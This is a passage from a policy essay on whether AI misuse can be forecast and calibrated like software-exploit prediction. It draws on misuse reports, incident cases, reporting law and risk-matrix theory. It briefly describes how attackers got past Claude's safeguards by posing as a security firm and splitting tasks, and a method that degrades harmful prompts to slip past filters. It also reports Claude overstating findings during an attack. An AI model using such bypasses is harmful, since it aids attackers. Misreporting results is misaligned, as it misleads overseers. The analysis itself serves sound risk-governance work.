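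Researchers can at least check the forecasts against new trials. The forecasters expect 7% of novices with AI to complete the tasks if researchers repeat the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. By their own estimates, their median probability of an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without.

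## Whether AI misuse leaves enough records to calibrate against

EPSS forecasts exploitation, which sensors record on thousands of vulnerabilities a month, so its developers can check its probabilities without relying on expert judgment. The fourth premise of the argument from software security is that AI evaluators have similar records or could collect them. They would need many similar cases, an event that people can count, sensors outside the AI companies, a short forecasting window, and attackers who change their habits slowly. AI misuse comes close to meeting these conditions for small, frequent events but falls far short for catastrophes.

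### Many similar cases

EPSS covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities, while AI companies rate whole models, and each leading developer releases only a few a year. Those models also differ in price, safeguards and who may use them, so they aren't closely comparable.

Misuse provides more cases to calibrate against than models do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and found 13,873 uses of 482 techniques, such as writing malware or stealing passwords. Murray and colleagues also mention a study that used more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI to examine how AI lowers attackers' costs.

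The 832 accounts can't supply a base rate, because Anthropic banned all of them. A statistical model can't learn what distinguishes attackers from other users unless its data also includes accounts that weren't misused. The study of EPSS that looked only at flaws in the KEV catalog had the same gap. The 832 are also only some of the accounts Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose the ones with enough detail to match to techniques, which may have favored attackers who used Claude heavily.

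### A countable event

EPSS counts recorded attempts to exploit a flaw. For AI misuse, there are at least three candidates for the event:

- A developer bans an account for malicious use.
- Attackers use AI somewhere in an operation against a victim.
- An operation does harm that would have been smaller, or wouldn't have happened, without AI.

These definitions give different answers for some of the best-known recent cases.

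On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America. They also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, thought AI was a shortcut for the Russians but gave the Iranians real help. It made the writing of seven invented journalists convincing enough to get nearly 100 articles published. Counting bans would miss this difference in how much AI helped each campaign.

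AI had a much larger part in the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It is harder to establish whether AI made a difference, because the group mostly used freely available hacking tools and a state could have hired more hackers. Anthropic's best evidence that it did is the speed, which reached several operations per second. Even if everyone agreed that AI made a difference, a database could record this as one campaign, about 30 attempts or a handful of intrusions.

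In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*). According to the exchange's account, summarized in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), a fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to run malicious code on a work computer. The attackers then used one of Binance's own internal AI tools to get into two colleagues' computers, which gave them the access they needed to drain the company's wallets.

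Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that none of the other steps required a model. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier", and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) took this to mean that AI was to blame. Neither man is neutral, since Segal sells a product that detects suspicious activity on video calls and Zhao founded the company that lost the money. Segal's reading fits the published details better, but it is still unclear whether the attackers could have reached the two computers without the AI tool.

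| Case | Did a developer ban accounts? | Did attackers use AI? | Did AI make a difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian influence campaign | Yes | Yes, mostly for internal reports | Probably little |
| Iranian influence campaign | Yes | Yes, for articles and pitches | Probably |
| Chinese espionage campaign | Yes | Yes, for most of the work | Probably, through speed and scale |
| Binance theft | No ban reported | Yes, the victim's own tool | Unclear |

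The middle question is the easiest to answer, and the answer is always "yes". That answer will become less informative as AI becomes ordinary office software, just as we would learn little about telephones by counting the crimes that involve one. The last question is the one that matters for deciding whether to release a model, but nobody can observe what the same attackers would have done without AI.

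One way around this is to grade an operation's effect without estimating how much AI contributed to it. Researchers can already grade influence campaigns on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a 1 means the campaign stayed within one community or platform, and a 6 means it led to a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. A forecaster could estimate the probability that a campaign will reach level 3 within 30 days.

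Raters would still disagree about some campaigns. The Russian operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. After a Polish news report about one such event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. Only some raters would count this suggestion as a policy response.

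The chat records can also mislead labellers. The Russians took credit in their reports for events they hadn't caused. In the Chinese campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anyone relying on the chat records alone would have counted too many successes, so a reliable label needs evidence from outside the conversation.

### Who holds the records

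Someone else usually holds that evidence. AI companies can see what attackers ask their models, while victims can see what happens on their own networks. If the Binance attackers had also used a chatbot to write the recruiter's messages, Binance couldn't have learned that from its own logs.

AI companies therefore supply most of the public record through reports on the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, from cyberattacks to weapons development, between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". The number of cases in such a report depends on what the company found worth publishing, so nobody can use it to calculate a rate or compare one year with the next.

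Each company also sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same name again noted that attackers may use different models at different stages. Adding up the companies' totals could therefore count one group twice, and no single company sees the whole operation. Attackers who run an open model on their own hardware don't appear in any company's logs.

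An account doesn't reliably identify its user either. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group stole companies' keys for paid access to AI models. Anthropic found that an attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Counting misuse by account would have attributed those attacks to the company whose key was stolen.

Sensors outside the AI company sometimes detect the same operation. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes Russian hackers who took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to spread malware, and notes that Microsoft had published its own report on this method in July. The two companies' records could in principle be matched, which would give the kind of independent check that EPSS gets from its sensor partners. But the AI company's records would be hard to replace. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025)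 reports that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said his team couldn't have connected a Chinese influence campaign's social media posts to its articles without seeing how the campaign used AI.

The company that rates a model's danger before release would also supply most of the evidence on whether the rating was right. A company that looks harder for misuse will appear to have a more dangerous model.

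Databases of AI incidents rely on news coverage rather than on developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize and label news articles. One of its entries, *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), describes how Binance's models stopped 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in a little over a year. Anyone using the monitor to count misuse would have to exclude entries like this one, which are about AI preventing harm, and would still miss every attack that no journalist heard about.

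A legal duty to report could fill some of these gaps. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Mayer Brown, 2025). But the threshold for a critical safety incident is high. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists as examples death or injury from a loss of control over a model or from someone gaining access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

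The law has its own test of whether AI made a difference. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute. A rival's model therefore doesn't count as an alternative source. Anthropic's jailbreak scale, by contrast, compares a jailbreak with everything attackers can already use, including other models.

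None of the four cases in the table would clearly require a report under this law. The influence and espionage campaigns caused no known deaths or damage near $1 billion. The Binance theft was large enough, but if Segal is right, the AI tool may not have contributed materially. Reporting events this rare is useful for accountability, but it would produce too few records to be much help with calibration.

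The reports will also be hard to link to evaluations. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the reporting system to collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The list omits the model's test results, its capability tier and the safeguards in place. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymized and aggregated information once a year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Outsiders therefore won't be able to tell which model a report concerned.

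### How safeguards change the record

Testing capability ratings by comparing models' scores on dangerous tasks with how much the models are later misused can give a strange result. All of the cyber cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the company's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved its strongest models, Fable and the Mythos models. Taken at face value, this would mean that more capable models are safer.

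Anthropic points out that its strongest models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and these safeguards may well be the main reason. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The absence of cases is consistent with any of these explanations.

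Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse one model, whose safeguards stop 98% of them, and 20 attempts to misuse another model that has no safeguards. Each model then has 20 successful misuses on record, so the two look equally dangerous by that measure. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that fully defeats the first model's safeguards, its count could rise to 1,000 while the other model's stays at 20.

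EPSS mostly avoids this problem because it counts attempts, so patching affects the harm from an attack much more than it affects the number of attempts recorded. AI companies could also count attempts by recording every harmful request their safeguards block.

Blocked requests are harder to interpret than attacks on a network, because the person's purpose is often unclear. The Chinese group told Claude it worked for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Real security testers make similar requests. In September 2026, Anthropic also said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, the radio station WDBO reported. Nobody knows how many of the blocked users would have gone on to build a weapon.

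Better detection can also distort a trend. Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 accounts a risk score and found that the share with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They concede that improved detection may have contributed. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching these accounts relative to low-risk ones. That is a large improvement for six months, but not impossible for a company actively looking for such accounts.

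A forecast of misuse also has to specify which safeguards will be in place. If a company sees a high forecast and adds protections, the attack may never happen, and the forecast will look too high even if it was right at the time. The company could ask for separate probabilities with and without the added safeguards, but it would observe only one of the two outcomes.

To link evaluation results to later misuse, researchers would need to know how many people had access to each model, how many tried to misuse it, and how many attempts the safeguards stopped. Murray and colleagues say that the shortage of data on harm from AI makes it hard to validate their risk estimates. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of how well tests detect dangerous abilities. They modeled capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds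 because risk thresholds would need more data on harm.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Even perfect records would contain few catastrophes. A clean record is still evidence, and there is a simple way to calculate how much. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean record happen only 5% of the time:

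(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Here a trial is one model-year, meaning one model in public use for one year.

| Model-years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the annual rate per model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten models, each used for two years, provide 20 model-years of records. If none of them contributes to a catastrophe, the record rules out only annual rates above about 14% per model. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 model-years without a catastrophe.

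The bound for the ten models also assumes that they are independent. But the same attackers can use any of them, and one new jailbreak method may work on many. If either all of the models or none of them would have contributed to a catastrophe in a given year, the record would amount to only two trials, and the upper bound would be 78%.

Shorter forecasting windows don't lower the annual upper bound. Cutting 20 model-years into 30-day windows produces about 240 trials, which lowers the upper bound to 1.2% per window, but compounding that over the 12 or so windows in a year brings the annual figure back to 14%. The 30-day window works for EPSS because attackers exploit thousands of flaws in that time.

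A short record without incidents also does little to show which forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster estimates a 0.1% annual chance of an incident per model and another estimates 1%. After 20 model-years without an incident, the evidence favors the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.2. After 300, the factor is about 15, which would persuade most people who started out undecided.

Even if a catastrophe happened, the estimate of the annual rate would be imprecise. One event in 20 model-years is consistent with annual rates from about 0.3% to 22%, allowing a 5% chance of error at each end. Developers would also change their models and safeguards in response, so the old rate might not apply to the next 20 model-years.

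Murray and colleagues observe that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. By this arithmetic, the bound is very loose. Four years without an attack, roughly the time since chatbots became popular, rule out only annual rates above about 53%. Nobody thinks the rate is anywhere near that high, but that judgment comes almost entirely from beliefs about attackers and laboratories.

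The same arithmetic applies to aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 aircraft-years. Showing compliance solely from a record without catastrophic failures would take three times as long, or about 342,000 aircraft-years. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and use a diagram called a fault tree to work out which combinations of failures would bring down an aircraft. This works because parts fail often enough to measure and engineers understand how the failures combine.

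### Attackers and models that change

A calibrated model is useful only while the future resembles its data. A version of EPSS lasts a year or two, but jailbreak testing suggests that AI can change quickly. CNAS reports that by January 2026, Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request.

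If the 198,000 failed attempts had been independent trials, the upper bound on the chance of success would have been about 1 in 66,000 per attempt. The failures were good evidence about the methods the testers had tried, but little evidence about methods that nobody had invented yet. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It starts with harmful prompts so garbled that some get past the model's filters, then removes the distortion step by step while improving the text that accompanies them. When the institute later tested Fable 5, a different model, it found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days.

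Attackers' habits change more slowly. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques stayed much the same over the year, and the median account used 16 techniques in each half. Accounts used Claude somewhat less for developing tools and somewhat more for exploring networks they had already entered. A model trained on data from the first half might have predicted the ordinary misuse of the second half fairly well.

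The way attackers combine these techniques has changed faster. In November 2025, Anthropic presented the Chinese campaign, in which AI agents carried out most of the attack, as the first of its kind. By September 2026, it had found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated. A forecast based on attackers who asked a chatbot for advice would have missed much of this change.

### Scoring something smaller than a model

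These difficulties are smaller for units that outnumber models and for events that happen every month. Each unit below could have its own 30-day forecast.

| Unit | Possible question for the next 30 days | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | Will anyone except its finders use it for a real attack? | Developers fix it, and attackers reword it |
| Technique | Will at least 20 accounts use AI for it? | The count depends on what developers detect |
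| Account | Will its owner attack an identified victim? | Developers ban it before anyone knows |
| Attack step | Will an attacker who tries it with AI succeed? | Developers and victims each hold half the record |

Jailbreaks are the closest equivalent to software flaws, since each is a specific weakness that someone discovers and others may use. But they lack the stable identity that a CVE entry gives a flaw. A jailbreak can be a short text, a general method or a trick that works on only one question, and a small change can get it past a filter that blocked the original. The government review process that CNAS proposes could produce a shared list of jailbreaks, but developers would have to search their logs for each one, because nobody else could see whether attackers were using it.

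Techniques already have identifiers and enough cases to calibrate against. With 482 techniques, a developer could forecast each one monthly and make 5,784 forecasts a year. Many would be too easy, because some techniques would almost never appear and others would pass almost any threshold every month, such as developing malware, which two thirds of the accounts used Claude to do. The useful forecasts would cover techniques in between, such as moving from one computer to another inside a network, which 54 accounts did. These forecasts would help defenders decide what to prepare for, but a developer couldn't use them to determine whether releasing a particular model had made attacks more common.

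There are enough accounts to test calibration. If a developer gave each of 832 independent accounts a 10% probability of attacking someone, it could check that figure to within about two percentage points. But the existing scores can't serve as forecasts. Guru and colleagues score each account from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. They add rather than multiply so that an account with working malware and no known victim still gets attention, and they say the result doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

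The researchers also describe movement inside a network as the strongest marker of high risk, because accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But the score partly reflects the same activity they are using to predict it, so this difference doesn't show that the activity goes along with harm. A proper test would compare each account's score with what its owner did afterwards, but banning the account usually makes that impossible. Developers can't let suspected attackers continue for a month to collect better data, though they could track groups that return with new accounts.

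Attack steps correspond to an aircraft's parts. SaferAI's estimates already break attacks into steps and rely on experts for the probability of each one. Data from real attacks could replace some of those guesses. If "a handful" of intrusions in the Chinese campaign meant four out of 30, the success rate would be 13%, with a 95% range from about 4% to 31%. The real range is wider because one group attacked all 30 targets. Reports on many such campaigns from both the AI company and the victims could narrow it, but companies would also have to report failed attacks. Binance did a little of this when it reported stopping 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but it didn't say how many involved AI.

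### From frequent misuse to catastrophe

Even if a developer could produce calibrated monthly forecasts of ordinary misuse, they would help predict catastrophes only if small and large harms come from the same process. Seismologists can estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from small ones because the number of earthquakes falls in a regular way as their size increases. Thefts might follow such a pattern, since the same criminals steal both small and large amounts.

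Even then, the answer would depend heavily on the pattern. Imagine 1,000 AI-assisted thefts a year of at least $1 million. If each tenfold increase in the loss makes thefts five times rarer, eight a year will reach $1 billion. If it makes them 20 times rarer, only one will every eight years. Both patterns could fit the small thefts fairly well if there were few records of larger ones.

The records are also thinnest for the parts of an attack that matter most. Guru and colleagues found that account holders mostly used Claude to prepare attacks. Moving inside a network made up only 0.7% of the recorded activity and gaining higher privileges made up 2.4%, although a severe attack on a large organisation usually requires both.

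The most serious attack in the data would have been hard to identify by counting techniques. The Chinese group behind it used 30, while the median account used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group got the maximum risk score because of how it linked techniques with little human help, and ATT&CK has no identifiers for that. A forecasting model trained on common misuse, and given only the list of techniques each account used, would probably have rated the group as ordinary.

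For biological weapons, there isn't even a series of smaller attacks to extrapolate from. A million blocked questions about dangerous viruses would be some evidence of curiosity and perhaps of intent, but almost none of how many people could grow a virus, avoid detection and release it. Laboratory trials can measure parts of that process, as the trial with 153 novices did. Estimates of how often anyone attempts the whole process still have to come from intelligence services and expert judgment.

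## Acting on tiers and acting on probabilities

Expert estimates of AI harm can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but governments and developers still have to decide what to do about each new model. A probability would help them more with some decisions than with others.

### What a probability adds

The simplest rule for acting on a probability is to compare the expected loss with the cost of preventing it:

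act if probability × loss > cost

The break-even probability is therefore the cost divided by the loss. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and apply it to choices such as whether to grit a road that might freeze. For the company that could avoid a $50,000 loss with a $700 patch, the break-even probability was 1.4%.

Different people have different break-even probabilities. Suppose a flaw gives attackers a 2% chance of breaking into a hospital and the same chance of breaking into a shop. Patching would cost the hospital $10,000 and an attack would cost it $5 million, so it breaks even at 0.2% and should patch. Patching would cost the shop $500 and an attack would cost it $10,000, so it breaks even at 5% and can wait. Both can use the same forecast, but a tier that required everyone to patch would be wrong for the shop.

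A probability adds less when one organisation is choosing between two options. If a developer adds safeguards whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, it doesn't matter whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.4%. A capability tier that began where the risk reaches 0.1% would lead to the same decision, and nobody would have to estimate a probability for each model.

For rare catastrophes, the rule is very sensitive to errors. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% to a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would prevent one in ten such outbreaks, and count the loss as $1 trillion:

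0.3% × 10% × $1 trillion = $300 million

The safeguard is worth buying only if the true probability is above 0.1%. At 0.03%, it prevents $30 million in expected losses, which is less than it costs. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, which makes the safeguard worth at most $5 million, and a quarter gave 1% or more, which makes it worth at least $1 billion.

Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to do nothing. Someone who thinks 0.3% and 0.03% are equally plausible should use the average, 0.165%, and buy the safeguard. But averages of tiny probabilities depend mostly on the highest estimates. If nine forecasters say 0.03% and one says 3%, the average is about 0.33%, and one person's estimate has determined whether to buy the safeguard.

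In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a probability needs support from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory. They considered forecasts of human extinction caused by AI to be opinions that look like measurements, because the forecasts have neither kind of support. They also argued that nobody can check a forecaster's skill on events this rare.

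This objection is strong for extinction and nearly as strong for the outbreak forecast. It is weaker for ransomware, which has many past cases. Decisions also imply a judgment about the probability even when no one states it. A government that accepts the other figures in the example but refuses to buy the safeguard is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%.

Officials can avoid false precision by stating a range and checking whether the break-even probability lies inside it. If every plausible estimate is above 0.1%, they don't need a more precise one. If the estimates run from 0.005% to 1%, the calculation can't settle the choice, and quoting only the median would hide this.

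### What tiers do well

People can agree on a capability tier before a product launch depends on it. The Georgetown University think tank CSET (2025) considers this critical, because a company that has already fixed its criteria can't loosen them just before a release.

Evaluators can also check a tier with a test, such as whether a model can break out of a hardened browser, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Koessler and colleagues consider capability results significantly less uncertain than risk estimates, which also depend on what attackers do.

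Tiers also allow quick action. When OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it could pause internal work without waiting for an estimate of how many people might misuse the model.

The disadvantage is that sorting cases into categories discards information. CERT/CC's *Combining EPSS with other Exploitation-Related Decision Points* quotes an example from FIRST's EPSS group, in which a cut-off at 50% puts flaws with probabilities of 49.9% and 50.1% in different categories, just as it does flaws with probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9%.

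### How risk matrices misrank

Combining two sets of categories can cause further problems. A risk matrix is a table that converts a likelihood rating and a severity rating into a priority. Suppose a company faces losses of up to $1 million, and rates a probability as high if it is at least 50% and a loss as high if it is at least $500,000. Two high ratings make a risk High priority, one makes it Medium, and none makes it Low.

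| Risk | Probability | Loss | Priority | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| B | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

B has more than twice the expected loss of A or C but gets the lowest priority.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) proved that this is a general problem. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and they can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. They can do worse than random choice when more likely harms tend to be smaller. AI misuse probably fits this pattern, since smaller harms such as scams are much more common than catastrophes.

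Careful design helps only partly. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions a matrix must meet to agree with a numerical ranking. One condition is that no top-priority cell shares an edge with a lowest-priority cell, because risks on either side of a shared edge can be almost equal. The matrix above meets this condition, and every High risk in it has a larger expected loss than every Low one, but the Medium category still causes errors.

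The risk consultant Talbot (2018) lists Cox's criticisms but still finds matrices useful for keeping a workshop on track and presenting complex data concisely. These are real benefits, though Cox noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

Capability tiers contain no likelihood rating, so they aren't risk matrices. Cox's results are a reason not to supply the missing rating with labels such as "unlikely".

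### Setting tiers from a limit on risk

It would be better to use probabilities to decide where the tiers go, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, then models how an AI capability could lead to harm and looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability tier, and evaluators test each new AI model against it.

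Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Experts estimate the addition for four levels of capability, with invented numbers:

| Capability level | Estimated addition (percentage points) | Addition if the experts are three times too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
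| 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

By the experts' estimates, level 3 is the first to exceed the limit, so a developer would need extra safeguards before releasing a level 3 model. If the estimates are three times too low, level 2 already exceeds the limit, and a cautious regulator would start the tier at level 2. Such an error still matters, but people can argue about the estimates before any particular model is waiting for release.

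Until risk estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform where tiers are set, but not determine it. They also allow companies to consult the thresholds directly in release decisions, as one consideration among several. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would help make tiers consistent. Without one, a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from biology than from hacking.

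Agreeing on the limit may be as hard as estimating the risk. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of this gap may reflect what each limit covers. US rocket launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about as strict.

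A numerical limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. Scoring their forecasts would do little to stop this. Under the Brier rule, a developer that believes the probability is 0.3% but reports 0.03% adds only (0.003 − 0.0003)², or about seven millionths, to its expected penalty, while the release could be worth billions of dollars. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors, and that a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one person to skew the overall estimate.

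*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) went further and proposed defining the tiers themselves by expected harm. The memo followed a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Where possible, each tier would correspond to a given chance of a given amount of harm. If those estimates were too uncertain, evaluators would use scenarios instead, and they would use capabilities only if scenarios didn't work either. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds for the time being.

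The Oxford memo presents cybersecurity as a field where numerical tiers may already fit. Attackers will probably use AI to exploit weak systems before they can break into strong ones, so minor harms should warn of major ones. Existing reporting systems will also record many of the attacks. This seems optimistic, because attack reports rarely establish how much AI contributed.

The safety buffers the memo recommends are useful for either kind of tier, and they should be larger where measurements are less certain and where the potential harm is worse. In the table above, moving the tier from level 3 to level 2 is a buffer against a threefold error. Caputo and colleagues also argue that governments and the public, not AI companies, should decide how much risk society accepts.

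### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), published in July, is a voluntary guide to the EU's rules for the most advanced models. A developer that signs it must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk. According to CSET, these risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

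The estimate can be a probability distribution, but it can also be the label "moderate" or a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. A developer can therefore comply without stating anything that others could score later, and can use the kind of matrix that Cox criticized.

The decision to release a model depends mainly on tiers. For each of the four risks that CSET lists, the developer must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The definitions may also include risk estimates. The developer must also apply a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Developers can't know that accuracy unless they record their estimates in a form they can check, so the margin gives them a reason to state probabilities.

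CSET points out that developers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only under limited conditions, although the EU's AI Office sees more. Independent evaluators generally get free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They can check what the model can do, but not an estimate of how many people will misuse it.

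### The nuclear precedent

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), an attempt to calculate the total risk from nuclear power. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They used fault trees and the failure rates of components such as pumps and valves to estimate how often each system would fail. They then multiplied the probabilities along each branch to get the probability of each kind of accident. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

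In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group couldn't determine whether the overall estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating its estimate of overall risk as reliable, but continued to support the method where the data were good enough.

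Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. US power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. If the estimate of one in 20,000 was right, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. The accident is evidence against the estimate, though one accident can't refute it.

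The study's comparisons were more useful than its estimate of total risk. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident later involved both a small leak and human error.

The NRC later gave numbers a more limited role in its safety goals, which it adopted on a trial basis in 1983 and in final form in 1986. Under one goal, the possibility of a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents. Other accidents killed about one in 2,000 Americans a year, so the limit was about one in two million a year. Nobody can observe a risk that small at a single plant, so the NRC also uses a core damage target of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Engineers can compare this target with estimates built up from a plant's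 components.

Regulators use the safety goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new requirements, as Koessler and colleagues point out. They propose a similar approach for AI, with a capability tier that evaluators can test and a risk threshold that justifies the tier.

Rasmussen's team could often use maintenance records to estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves would fail. AI has no equivalent parts, so SaferAI has to ask experts for the probability of each step. AI models also change much faster than plant designs. WASH-1400 left out sabotage, whose probability the team had no good way to calculate, but AI misuse consists entirely of deliberate attacks. The NRC couldn't defend its overall figure even with maintenance records, so a total for AI deserves less trust, though estimates for single steps may still be useful.

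### A decision tree without scores

Software security has a way to act on likelihood without stating a probability. SSVC, the decision tree that CERT/CC designed as an alternative to CVSS, takes answers to a few questions and returns an action. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* argues that numbers are more useful when data for the decision is available and the people involved agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management meets neither condition. EPSS has millions of attack records, which weakens the claim about data, but AI misuse is much further than vulnerability management from meeting either condition.

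The US government now uses this approach for its own computers. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer others. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the directive's deadlines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein.

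An agency answers four yes-or-no questions. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog? Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate an attack? Would an attack give them total control, or only partial? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations:

| System exposed? | Attack automatable? | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
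| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and investigation |

The investigation is a check for whether attackers have already broken in.
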